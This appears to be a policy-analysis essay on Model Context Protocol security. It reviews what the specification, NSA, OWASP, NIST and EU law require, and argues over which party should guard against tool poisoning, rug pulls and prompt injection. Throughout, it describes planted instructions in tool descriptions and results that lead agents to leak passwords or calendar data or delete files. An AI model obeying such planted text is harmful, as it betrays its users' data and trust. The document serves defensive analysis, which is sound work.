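The specification has stricter rules for some less important fields than for tool descriptions. A client can accept a description with instructions to read the user's passwords and still conform, but it MUST treat a tool's icon as untrusted input and reject icon addresses that use unsafe formats. A server can also have some of a tool's parameters copied into the headers of a web request. If it gives one of those headers an invalid name, a client connecting over the web MUST drop the whole tool.

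### What servers, clients and hosts have to do

Under the protocol's security rules, servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call their tools, and "sanitize tool outputs". Sanitising a web page means removing or disabling anything a browser would run, but the term has no settled meaning for prose. An operator could strip invisible characters from a weather report and claim to have complied, even though a planted instruction in plain English would still get through.

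The MCP specification sets these four duties and several more about logging in, so the draft that an individual contributor submitted to the IETF goes too far in claiming that the specification has no normative security requirements. However, no capitalised requirement covers what a tool description may contain.

The protocol's rules for clients are mostly recommendations, marked SHOULD. Clients should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user a call's inputs before sending them, validate results before passing them to the model, and keep a log. Shaikh and Montaruli report that frameworks add results to the conversation without validating them. Frameworks that do this ignore a recommendation but don't violate a requirement.

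The host has the broadest role. According to the Model Context Protocol architecture page, it enforces security policies and consent requirements, while each client maintains the boundaries between servers. The page describes these roles without the capitalized words, such as MUST, that mark formal requirements. The core documents assign work only to hosts, clients and servers. Under them, a framework has duties only to the extent that it acts as a client, and registries and model developers have none.

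A server's list of tools MUST NOT differ from one connection to the next. This could help reviewers a little, because a server can't conform while giving a registry's scanner one list and users another. But the list MAY change over time and MAY depend on the caller's permissions, so a server could still give a reviewer's test account a shorter list than it gives a paying customer. A dishonest operator could also break the rule, and would be hard to catch unless somebody compared the lists.

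### What the July revision changed

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol mainly changes how clients and servers exchange messages. It removes sessions, so a server that has to remember something between calls now gives the client a "handle", such as a shopping basket's number, which the model includes in later calls. Servers can no longer send a client unprompted requests for information. They must wait for a request from the client and reply that they need more input.

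The login rules became stricter. If a login service's reply names its issuer, the client MUST check that name before continuing. The client also MUST NOT use credentials from one login service with another. These rules protect accounts and don't affect tool descriptions.

The main consent principles have the same wording as in the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025). That version also included a principle that users must approve "sampling", which lets a server request text from the host's model. The draft of the new opening page omits that principle. The maintainers have deprecated sampling, but it will keep working for at least twelve months.

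The revision also gives servers more ways to supply content. With MCP Apps, an official extension, a server can send an interactive page that the host displays in a closed frame inside the conversation. Tools declare their page templates in advance so that hosts can "security-review them before anything runs", according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Another extension listed in the draft, Skills over MCP, delivers detailed instructions for an agent's work. Hosts that accept these skills have another kind of tool-provided text to check.

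### Did the revision move enforcement to developers?

In the VentureBeat article *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the revision "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* summarizes the revision in much the same way. Whether this is right depends on the kind of enforcement.

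| Question | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 | Where the work moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user consent to this call? | Left to the host | Left to the host | Nowhere |
| Is the description safe and accurate? | Left to whoever chose to check | Left to whoever chooses to check | Nowhere |
| Does this call belong with earlier ones? | Optional session number in the protocol | Handle that the server creates and checks | To server developers |
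| Which login service issued these credentials? | Fewer checks | Client has to check and keep credentials separate | Into the protocol's rules |
| Can a server prompt the user unasked? | Yes, if the client supported it | Only in reply to a client's request | Into the protocol's rules |

Kale is right about sessions, because server developers now have to design their own handles and careless developers will get it wrong. But he goes too far in calling a stolen handle a valid credential. The specification advises servers with logins to treat a handle as a name and check on every call that the caller may use it. A stranger with someone else's handle, such as a basket number, would then get an error. Kale's warning does apply to servers without logins, where anyone who knows the handle can use it, and to servers that skip the check. An attacker could also plant text that gets the user's own agent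 to misuse a handle, and the check would pass because the caller is authorized.

For logins, the revision shifted work in the opposite direction. Akamai, a security vendor, says the revision ends session hijacking within the protocol, unsolicited prompts from servers and weak authentication methods, but also warns of new risks. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, presents the changes as clarifying who trusts whom.

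The protocol never enforced any requirements for tool descriptions or results. Hosts and developers were already fully responsible for verifying them in 2025, so the claim that this responsibility moved is wrong.

### The NSA's advice

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation*, an information sheet on MCP. The sheet draws on the 2025 specification and predates the July revision. It advises organisations that adopt MCP in sensitive settings, and includes some advice for developers of clients and servers. The advice does not bind private companies, although a defence contractor might find it hard to justify ignoring it.

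The agency warns about the rug pull, in which a trusted server gains new abilities or access to new data, and says users often "are not prompted for informed consent" when this happens. But none of the nine headings in its recommendations is about asking users to approve a server again. The closest recommendation is to keep an inventory of every tool and its version, which would help only if somebody noticed the change and the server reported its version accurately.

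Its recommendations on confinement are more useful. An organisation should sort its tools into zones according to the data they may handle, so that a weather tool works only with public data and tools that reach health records are kept apart. The organisation should also filter outgoing traffic against a list of permitted addresses, and run servers locally when they process private data. Under these rules, the weather company from the earlier examples couldn't have got an employee's calendar, whatever it wrote in its tool's description.

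The NSA also recommends adding signatures and expiry times to messages. These would let the recipient verify who sent a message and that it wasn't an old one being replayed, but not that its content was safe.

The NSA goes further than the specification on tool results. It says organisations should treat the output of every tool as untrusted, including tools they have vetted, and filter it by length, forbidden keywords and signs of prompt injection. There is good reason to doubt the first two filters, because similar rules missed more than half of the attack scenarios when Shaikh and Montaruli tried them on tool descriptions. The NSA also cautions that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature.

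Its advice on logs is easier to follow. It recommends recording the exact inputs of every call and, where feasible, a hash of the result. A log would help an investigator work out which server's text came before a harmful call, though it wouldn't stop an attack.

### OWASP and NIST

Tool poisoning is third on the list of ten MCP risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software flaws. OWASP defines it as an adversary compromising the tools, plugins or outputs that a model depends on, to manipulate the model with malicious, misleading or biased context. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes tool results as well as descriptions, and it overlaps with number six, prompt injection. An organisation that counts incidents by OWASP category will need to decide which of the two covers a poisoned web page returned by an uncompromised tool.

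The list is still in beta, and OWASP is collecting feedback on it. It is meant for developers and security staff, but its definition of tool poisoning doesn't say whether the server's operator, the host or somebody else should prevent it. *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a guide from the security vendor Cycode, gives the main defence as signing and pinning tools and scanning their descriptions. Only the scanning could help against a description that was malicious from the start.

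The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers less on this subject so far. NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to Cycode. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning includes prompt injection through outside text but doesn't require anyone to prevent it. Companies mostly adopt NIST's standards voluntarily, though a contract or a regulator can make them compulsory.

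### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has two laws that might apply to a faulty tool description. The Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Under the Act, the manufacturer is whoever develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even if it is free.

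A commercial host such as a desktop assistant or code editor fits this definition well, as does a server that a company supplies commercially as a program for users to install. The Act covers remote processing only if the product needs it for one of its functions and the product's manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it. A search server run by the host's own developer therefore probably counts as part of the host, but the weather company's server probably doesn't, because another company designed it. The Act may therefore apply to a server that users can inspect on their own machines but not to one whose code and text the operator can change at any time.

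Open-source software falls under the Act only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a free server has no duties. A company that gives away a framework to sell a paid service around it may well be a manufacturer. A foundation that supports open-source software intended for commercial use can be an "open-source software steward", with lighter duties and no fines. A manufacturer that builds free components into a product must check that they don't compromise its security. This duty probably doesn't cover a server that a user connects after buying the host, because the host's manufacturer didn't build it in.

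It is less clear whether a fault in text counts as a vulnerability under the Act. The Act defines software as computer code, which suggests that a paragraph of English isn't software. But it defines a vulnerability as any weakness or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A host that leaks passwords because of a sentence in a tool's description seems to have such a weakness, even if the sentence itself isn't software. The Context7 flaw, which lay in the delivery of other people's text, has an entry in the US vulnerability database. This shows that security professionals already treat such flaws as vulnerabilities, though it doesn't settle the question under European law.

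On this reading, the Act taken literally could ban every host whose model reads outside text. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and all such hosts are open to some prompt injection. But the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, so authorities will more likely ask whether the manufacturer foresaw poisoned text and limited the damage. No authority has decided this yet, because that part of the Act doesn't apply until 11 December 2027.

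The duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale. When a manufacturer learns that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A host's manufacturer that discovered a real tool-poisoning campaign would therefore have to decide within a day whether the flaw was in its own product.

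### The revised Product Liability Directive

The second law, the revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they weren't negligent. It explicitly covers software, whether installed or used as an online service. A remote server outside the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore still count as a product under the directive. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

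| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: deadline for national laws; new rules for products that reach the market after this date |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: the remaining duties, including security requirements for new products |

The directive's preamble distinguishes software from information, which is not a product. In a 2021 case that illustrates the possible effect, the EU's Court of Justice held under the older directive that bad health advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had printed a tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed it was injured.

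A guide on a documentation service looks a lot like that health tip. A tool description is harder to classify because it is text, but it comes inside a program and is meant to control how another program behaves. A court could reasonably treat it as part of the server's software.

A claim against the host might avoid the question. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with the one in dispute, and a host that supports MCP is partly meant to connect to strangers' servers. The claimant would argue that a safe host wouldn't delete a user's photographs because of a sentence in a weather tool's description. The host's manufacturer couldn't reduce its liability because an attacker also contributed to the harm. But it could argue that the weather server was never part of its product. Under the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it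 technically possible or recommending a brand.

The directive's scope is limited more by the types of harm it covers than by its definition of a product. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they didn't use for professional purposes. They can't claim for a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss by itself. If the weather company obtained a user's travel plans, the directive would offer nothing, though data protection law might. The directive also wouldn't cover a payment that an agent sent to the wrong account. In Noma's demonstration against Context7, it wouldn't cover the stolen passwords, and it would cover the deleted files only if they were personal, if at all.

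The directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the injured person can claim against the company but not the volunteer developer. Registries that only list servers are unlikely defendants, although the directive covers some online marketplaces that present another trader's product as their own.

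A rug pull might bring an older server under the new rules, because under the directive a substantial modification can count as putting a new product on the market. If the weather company launched its server in 2025 and added the calendar instruction in January 2027, a claimant could argue that the addition changed the tool's purpose and created a new risk. The company would reply that it had only edited a description. No court has ruled on this, or on whether a tool description is software or information, because the rules don't take effect until December.

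### Party by party

| Party | Duty | Source | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server operator | Validate inputs, control access, sanitise outputs | MCP specification | MUST, but only to conform to the standard |
| Server operator | Offer the same tools on every connection with the same permissions | MCP specification | MUST, with changes over time allowed |
| Client | Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | MCP specification | MUST, with "trusted" left undefined |
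| Client | Validate results, show inputs, ask about sensitive operations | MCP specification | SHOULD |
| Host | Get explicit consent before sharing data or using a tool | MCP specification, opening page | Lower-case "must"; the protocol can't enforce it |
| Framework | The client's duties, if it acts as a client | MCP specification | As for clients |
| Registry | None in the core specification; its own listing rules apply | The registry's policies | Terms between the registry and publishers |
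| Model developer | None in the core specification | – | – |
| User | Understand what a tool does before authorising it | MCP specification, opening page | Lower-case "should" |
| Organisation using MCP | Separate data zones, filter outputs, sign messages, keep logs | NSA | Advice |
| Developers and security staff | Guard against tool poisoning | OWASP | Advice, in a beta version |
| Manufacturer of a commercial host, installable server or framework | Report exploited vulnerabilities; meet security requirements from December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Law, with fines; untested for faults in text |
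| Manufacturer of commercial software, including online services | Compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost personal data | Product Liability Directive | Law, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026; untested for faults in text |

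## Who should carry the duty: the arguments for each party

Few existing rules make anyone responsible for checking what a tool description means. Researchers have asked several organisations that build MCP software to do part of this checking, and the organisations have mostly answered that someone else is responsible.

### Five reports, all rejected

Before publishing their study of frameworks, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to LangChain, Microsoft, deepset (which makes Haystack) and the team behind MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build clients and servers. The four organisations rejected all five reports.

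| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK team | Rug pulls | The host's review of tool calls provides the protection |
| LangChain | Authenticity of data | The library passes on MCP content as it is and isn't the place to validate it |
| LangChain | A check on tool inputs that the library skips for MCP tools | The library works as intended |
| Microsoft (AutoGen) | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker would already have to control a server, and AutoGen's documentation treats servers as trusted |
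| deepset (Haystack) | Tool poisoning | Users should vet a server as they would any other outside service |

Microsoft's answer is about AutoGen, but the experiment used AG2, a separate framework. deepset promised to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

The SDK team replied that the host guards against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls, and that "a notification the attacker controls" offers no protection. The team is right about the notification, but the model has already read the new description by the time the host reviews a call. An SDK could also compare the new description with the old one without relying on a notice from the server.

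LangChain's answer makes more sense for prose than for its second case, in which the library silently skipped checking whether a tool's inputs matched the tool's schema. Ordinary code can do that check exactly, without judging what a sentence means.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no layer of the stack accepts responsibility for agent security. Their evidence is narrower, because they sent reports only to makers of SDKs and frameworks. They didn't ask registries, model providers or makers of finished hosts, some of which have accepted some responsibility. Anthropic's directory, for example, rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions.

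The rejections also overlap more than they seem to. The "users" of Haystack and AutoGen are developers, so asking users to vet servers means asking whoever builds the application. In MCP's terms, that application is the host, which is also the party the SDK team named. The disagreement is about whether the host's developer should have to vet servers alone.

### A parallel dispute about commands

In April 2026 the security company OX Security had a similar argument with Anthropic over who should be responsible. It concerned commands that run on a computer, not text that a model reads, so it isn't evidence about tool poisoning. But the two sides gave much the same reasons as in the argument over tool poisoning.

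When an MCP application uses a server on the same machine, it starts the server by running a command from its settings. OX found that the official SDK would run any command it received, even one that didn't start a server. An attacker who could change the settings could therefore take over the machine. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers first noticed this in the application GPT Researcher. They assumed the fault was in its LangChain component, then traced it to Anthropic's code. LangChain and Anthropic both said the behaviour was expected.

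Anthropic told OX that this wasn't a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That answer is reasonable for a code editor that asks before changing its settings. Of the five coding tools OX lists as vulnerable, only Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user. The answer is weaker for web applications where a stranger could enter the command without logging in, as in several of OX's other cases.

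OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argues for a single fix in the SDK, such as a list of permitted commands, which would protect every project built on it. Without that fix, the researchers made more than 30 separate disclosures. Of the ten products in their published list, three had a patch, one had a warning, and six were marked only as "reported". OX sells software that detects the problem, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but the list still shows how slowly products get fixed when each project has to make its own patch.

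By OX's paraphrase, Anthropic said that the SDK's behaviour is a secure default and that developers are responsible for cleaning up the input. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports OX's reply that relying on developers is dangerous given their record on security. The researchers told ITPro, "Developers are not security engineers".

A central fix is easier for commands than for descriptions. An SDK can check a command against a list of safe ones, but nobody can list everything a safe description might contain. OX's argument does apply to pinning, because comparing two hashes doesn't require understanding either text.

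### Four tests for assigning a duty

People in these disputes often give different kinds of reasons for making someone responsible. Four tests help to separate them:

- **Knowledge:** Who has the information needed to recognise the danger, or could easily get it?
- **Timing:** Who could stop it earliest?
- **Cost:** Who could prevent it most cheaply, counting the costs to everyone else?
- **Benefit:** Who gains from taking the risk?

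The knowledge test matters because giving a party the duty to notice something it cannot see can only lead to blame. Timing also matters, since one early intervention can protect everyone further along.

Legal scholars call the party that does best on the cost test the "cheapest cost avoider". If a registry spends ten minutes reviewing a description for 5,000 users, that is far less work than the almost 42 hours it would take for each user to spend 30 seconds on it. But a review also burdens other people, such as a developer whose honest correction has to wait in a queue.

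The benefit test is about incentives. A company that earns money from connecting agents to tools, while others bear the losses, will tend to connect too many tools. Making it pay for some of the losses gives it a reason to be careful.

OX argues for fixing the SDK mainly because a fix there would take the least effort. deepset would leave the vetting to developers, mainly because they choose which servers to connect and can investigate them first. Both could be right, since the party that knows the most about a server isn't always the one that can act with the least effort.

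### MCP-DPT and the earliest boundary

MCP-DPT, a taxonomy published by Rostamzadeh and colleagues in April 2026, assigns 49 attacks collected from earlier research to layers of defence, mainly by timing. Each attack has a primary layer, the earliest point at which somebody has enough authority and information to prevent it, and a secondary layer, where somebody can limit the damage if prevention fails. The assignments do not depend on how often an attack happens or succeeds.

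| Primary layer | Attacks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Host | 13 | Theft of credentials, instructions planted in files |
| Client or SDK | 11 | Collecting more information than a task needs |
| Model provider | 9 | Prompt injection, changing the agent's goal |
| Server | 6 | Planting instructions in a function's result |
| Registry and supply chain | 6 | Tool poisoning, imitating a trusted tool |
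| Network | 4 | Intercepting messages between client and server |

The registry is responsible for checking for tool poisoning because it controls how servers enter the ecosystem. It can check a tool description before anyone connects to the server, which is earlier than a host can act. This only works if the description passes through a registry, and many users install servers straight from public repositories.

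The assignment can also look odd, because the model receives tool descriptions and web pages as text in the same context. Yet the registry is responsible for an instruction to send someone's passwords to a stranger if it appears in a tool description, and the model provider is responsible if it appears in a web page. There is still some logic to this split, since a registry can review a description in advance but can't review every page that a tool might return.

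The rug pull shows the limits of assigning duties by timing. Rostamzadeh and colleagues use it as their example of defence in layers. The tool passes review at the registry but later turns malicious, and only the host can see the change. By their definition, though, the primary layer must have enough information to prevent the attack. A registry that has reviewed only the original version lacks that information, which suggests that the host should be the primary layer for this attack.

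The researchers also checked 13 existing defences to see which of the 49 attacks each one covers. A mark in their table means that a defence could detect, block or constrain an attack, whether or not anyone has measured how often the defence succeeds. Most of the 13 get a mark for tool poisoning. The three-rule scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built could probably earn the same mark, although it missed 25 of their 45 attack scenarios. The table is therefore better evidence of where developers have focused their efforts than of how well anyone is protected.

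### The end-to-end argument

A much older idea about computer networks favours checking at the host. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, ask where a designer should put a function such as error checking. They use the example of copying a file from one computer to another:

1. The first computer reads the file from its disk, and the disk may return the wrong data.
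2. Software on that computer copies the data and may make a mistake.
3. The network carries the data and may change or lose some of it.
4. The second computer copies the data again and writes it to its own disk.

The network could run its own checks, but these would catch only errors at step 3. To be sure of the result, the program at the receiving end has to read the finished copy, calculate a checksum (a short value computed from the data) and compare it with the original's. If they differ, it tries again. Once the program does this, checks inside the network only reduce the number of retries. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that some functions can work "completely and correctly" only with the help of the application at the end points.

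They also describe a failure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the network checked data each time it travelled from one gateway computer to the next, but not while a gateway was storing it. Programmers assumed that these checks protected the data for the whole journey. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million. The data still passed the check on each link, but over time the swaps damaged source files for an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

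The same reasoning applies to tool-provided text, because only the host has access to everything that determines whether a description is safe. A registry's approval, like the check between two gateways, is useful but doesn't cover what happens after the text leaves the registry.

Backslash Security's *Simulating a Context-Poisoning Vulnerable MCP Server* (2025) applies the end-to-end principle to MCP and favors putting the protection on the client side. If every server had to clean the text it collected from websites, each developer would have to build the same feature, and users would depend on the weakest implementation. Backslash's own protection, a set of instructions telling the model to be suspicious, stopped the attack in a demonstration. The company acknowledges that such instructions don't work reliably with every model or in every run.

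### Where the comparison with networks breaks down

Matching checksums are almost proof that a file arrived intact, but a host has no equivalent test for whether a text is safe. An earlier check can therefore prevent harm that the host would have missed.

Suppose a registry misses a share *r* of poisoned descriptions, and the host misses a share *h* of those that get past the registry. The share that gets past both is

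*r* × *h*.

If the host were perfect, *h* would be zero and the registry would add nothing to safety, as in the file example. But if the host misses 10% of poisoned descriptions, a registry that catches half of them could reduce the share missed from 10% to 5%. The benefit will usually be smaller, because descriptions that get past a registry are more likely to get past a host too. If both use the same scanner, *h* is 100% and the second check catches nothing new.

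The original argument also assumed that the two ends were cooperating. David Clark, who co-wrote it, later reconsidered this assumption with Marjory Blumenthal in *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (2011). They point out that people now exchange messages with senders they don't trust, and that it can make sense to filter spam and viruses along the way. A mail service can compare messages sent to many people, stop a virus before it reaches a vulnerable computer, and save users the trouble of running a filter.

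A registry can compare thousands of servers and save each host from repeating the same checks. It can also remove a poisoned description before a model reads it, which is valuable because reading the text exposes the model to the attack.

Clark and Blumenthal propose replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", the principle that a function belongs wherever a system's users can trust someone to perform it well. For an agent, the real end point is the user. The host, the registry and the model all work on the user's behalf, so the user can delegate checking to any of them.

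This works best when users can change provider. Clark and Blumenthal describe a volunteer in Africa whose internet provider kept losing her email. She had no practical alternative, so she and her correspondents had to number their messages and confirm receipt of each one. Someone whose host accepts servers from only one directory would be in a similar position if that directory did its job badly.

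### Servers and registries

A server's operator starts with more information than anyone else. The operator wrote the descriptions, knows what the code does, and often knows which parts of a result came from strangers. For example, an honest operator can label a customer's message as a quotation before any client receives it.

However, the operator may also be the attacker. A rule against poisoned descriptions won't deter an operator who writes one deliberately, unless they expect to be caught. The duty is more useful against careless operators, and it gives victims a claim against the operator if they can identify them.

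Operators also can't control what happens to their text after they send it. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a server that connects agents to a store of passwords and keys. It lists changed tool descriptions among the risks but excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI models. The exclusion is sensible because HashiCorp doesn't choose the model, but it leaves another party to address those weaknesses.

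A registry can protect all its users with one reviewer, and it can remove a server that breaks its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that a directory can set rules for descriptions and scan for violations.

However, a registry reads the text at one moment, usually without seeing results or later changes. Many also do little checking. OX Security got a malicious test entry into 9 of the 11 registries it tried. This shows how those registries worked at the time, but not what a well-funded one could do. OX still advises installing servers only from official or verified sources, which suggests it blames the quality of the checking rather than the idea of a registry.

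A legal duty to review every server might also reduce the number of registries. A company that sells AI subscriptions can pay reviewers, but volunteers who run a free catalogue probably can't. They might close it or list only servers from well-known companies, and small developers would then find it harder to reach users.

### Frameworks and hosts

Frameworks could protect many applications with little overhead. LangChain alone has about 126 million downloads a month, so a protection built into it would reach many applications. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that frameworks pin tool descriptions and schemas and scan the text for suspicious patterns, none of which requires running a model. The frameworks they tested fetch a server's tool list at most once per session, so the delay would be negligible.

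The end-to-end argument partly supports LangChain's reply that a library should pass information on unchanged. Saltzer and colleagues warn that when a shared layer performs a function, even applications that don't need it bear the overhead. A developer who writes both the agent and its server gains little from scanning their own descriptions, and the scan would wrongly flag about 7% of harmless ones. The shared layer may also lack the information to do the job well.

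This is a good objection to a compulsory text filter but a weak one to change detection. A framework could detect changes by default and let developers switch the feature off. The application would have to do a little work to give the framework somewhere to store the hashes between sessions. Developers who never think about the problem, the ones OX is worried about, would then get some protection.

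The argument for hosts is that they control which text enters the context and which calls leave it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the host as the last point that programmers control before a tool runs. A commercial host also gains from the risk, because customers will pay more for an agent that can use more tools.

But a host can't reliably tell whether text is safe, and it usually can't inspect a remote server's code. If the law made hosts guarantee the safety of all the text they accepted, they might allow only servers from large companies, or only their own. Users would lose useful tools, and the biggest host makers would gain even more control over which tools people can use.

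A narrower duty would avoid much of this. A host can detect a changed description, keep the new text from the model until someone approves it, and limit what the agent can do with private data. The host's maker can show that the host did these things even if an attack gets through. The narrower duty is more useful than a duty to recognise all malicious text, which every host would eventually breach.

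### Model providers and users

Model providers are few, and they are the only parties that can train a model to resist planted instructions. The large differences between models suggest that this training, or something else the providers do, matters a lot. Improving one popular model also protects every host that uses it, with no work from the hosts' developers.

But training can't supply missing facts, such as who owns an unfamiliar address, or whether a description has changed when the model receives only the latest version. The provider of an open model also can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. No provider can honestly promise that its model will resist every attack, but a provider could publish how often attacks succeed against each version and give notice before changing one, so that hosts would know what they were relying on.

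The first argument for leaving the decision to users is that they have a right to take risks. Someone may reasonably decide that an unknown developer's calendar tool is worth the risk. Users also benefit directly from the tool and know things about their own wishes that no one else does.

Users' permission can only shift responsibility to them for risks they had a fair chance to understand, and approval prompts often don't give them that chance. A developer or company administrator has a better chance of understanding the risks than someone in the middle of a task, so it matters which kind of user deepset or Anthropic has in mind.

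A user's permission also doesn't cover harm to other people. An accountant can accept a risk to their own photographs, but not to their clients' tax records on the same computer.

### One changed description, four answers

In the weather company example, a user has approved the company's remote server, and a month later the company adds the instruction to collect travel plans from the user's calendar. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients don't prompt the user for approval again after such a change.

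The four tests give different answers, partly depending on the company's intentions:

| Test | If the company is careless | If the company is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company, which knows what it changed | The client or host, if it kept a copy or hash of the approved text |
| Timing | The company, before it publishes the change | A directory that supplies a reviewed copy of the description; otherwise the client |
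| Cost | The SDK or framework for detecting the change; a directory or administrator for judging it | The same |
| Benefit | The company, which gets the data | The company, followed by the maker of the host |

Under three of the tests, a careless company should have reviewed its own change. Only the cost test suggests giving some of that work to others. The tests no longer lead to the same answer when the company is dishonest. It still gains most, but it won't enforce a rule against itself, so somebody else has to act.

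The cost test gives two answers because detecting a change and judging it are different jobs. Comparing two hashes takes a program very little computation, but deciding whether the new text is acceptable takes a person's time. If 5,000 people each use the same 20 servers, and each server changes its descriptions once a month, asking every user to review every change would require 100,000 decisions a month. A directory could review the changes for everyone with 20 decisions a month, though it wouldn't know what each user was willing to share.

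The argument for the directory is that it can check a tool description before agents read it, but this holds only if clients use the directory's copy. OpenAI's directory once worked this way. Clients normally get descriptions straight from the server, so a directory may learn that a description has changed only after thousands of agents have read the new version.

It seems best to apply the tests in order. The knowledge test rules out anyone who couldn't have found out about the change, which here means the model and, unless the host shows the new text, the user. Among the remaining parties, the cost test should decide who does each job, counting a late response as costly because more people get hurt. The benefit test can then decide who pays.

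Under this division of duties, the SDK or framework would compare hashes after the weather company's change, and the host would withhold the new description. A directory or administrator, where there is one, would review it, and the user would decide about the calendar. The host's maker would pay for most of the protection, and the weather company would be liable for what it did with the data.

The division of duty would be different for other attacks. If the weather company left its description unchanged and put the same instruction in a forecast, there would be no approved version to compare the forecast with. More of the duty would then fall on the host, because it could still limit access to the calendar.

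### Can everyone be responsible?

Dividing the work like this is a form of shared responsibility. Cloud computing companies do something similar, publishing lists of which security tasks are theirs and which are their customers'. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the basic reason for applying this approach to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is that several owners control different parts of the system and none controls the whole. Community pages published under the MCP name also divide the work, leaving enforcement while agents are running mainly to one working group and associating the identity and origin of servers with two others.

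Critics reply that sharing the duty among all parties leaves no one responsible. Shaikh and Montaruli describe each layer as passing the problem to the next, and argue that neither the market nor regulation gives any layer enough reason to act. European rules on product security and liability may change some of those incentives, but their application to tool descriptions is untested.

The OX dispute is good evidence for the criticism. GPT Researcher used LangChain's code, which used Anthropic's, and both LangChain and Anthropic said that their code behaved as expected. A user of GPT Researcher would have had trouble working out whom to complain to. Rostamzadeh and colleagues make the related point that defences can fail silently where one layer meets another. A host's developers may skip a check because they assume the registry did it, while the registry's operators leave it to the host.

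Giving each party a precise list of tasks would help, but it wouldn't be enough. On MIT's network, each link did its assigned check correctly, but the damage happened inside a gateway, which no one had thought to check. Any list will also miss kinds of attack that appear after it is written.

Someone must therefore answer to the user for whatever the lists leave out. Credit cards are a useful model. Clark and Blumenthal mention card companies as third parties that let customers deal with merchants they don't trust. Under many card schemes, a customer who finds a fraudulent charge can complain to the bank that issued the card, without having to work out whether the merchant, its payment service or someone else was at fault. The companies can settle that afterwards under their contracts.

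For a commercial agent, the host's maker is the best candidate to carry the duty. It has a direct relationship with the user, controls what enters the context, and can keep the records needed to trace an attack. It can also negotiate with directories, model providers and large server operators, which an individual user can't. The other parties would keep their own duties, and the host's maker could try to recover its losses from whichever of them had failed.

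This would make some agents more expensive and some hosts more selective about which servers they accept. It would also work badly for free hosts, because a volunteer who publishes one has no income to compensate anyone with and no contracts with the other parties. A volunteer could still pin descriptions by default and explain clearly what the host doesn't check. A company that gives such a host to its employees could take on the remaining responsibility, because it chooses the software and usually has someone who can vet the servers.
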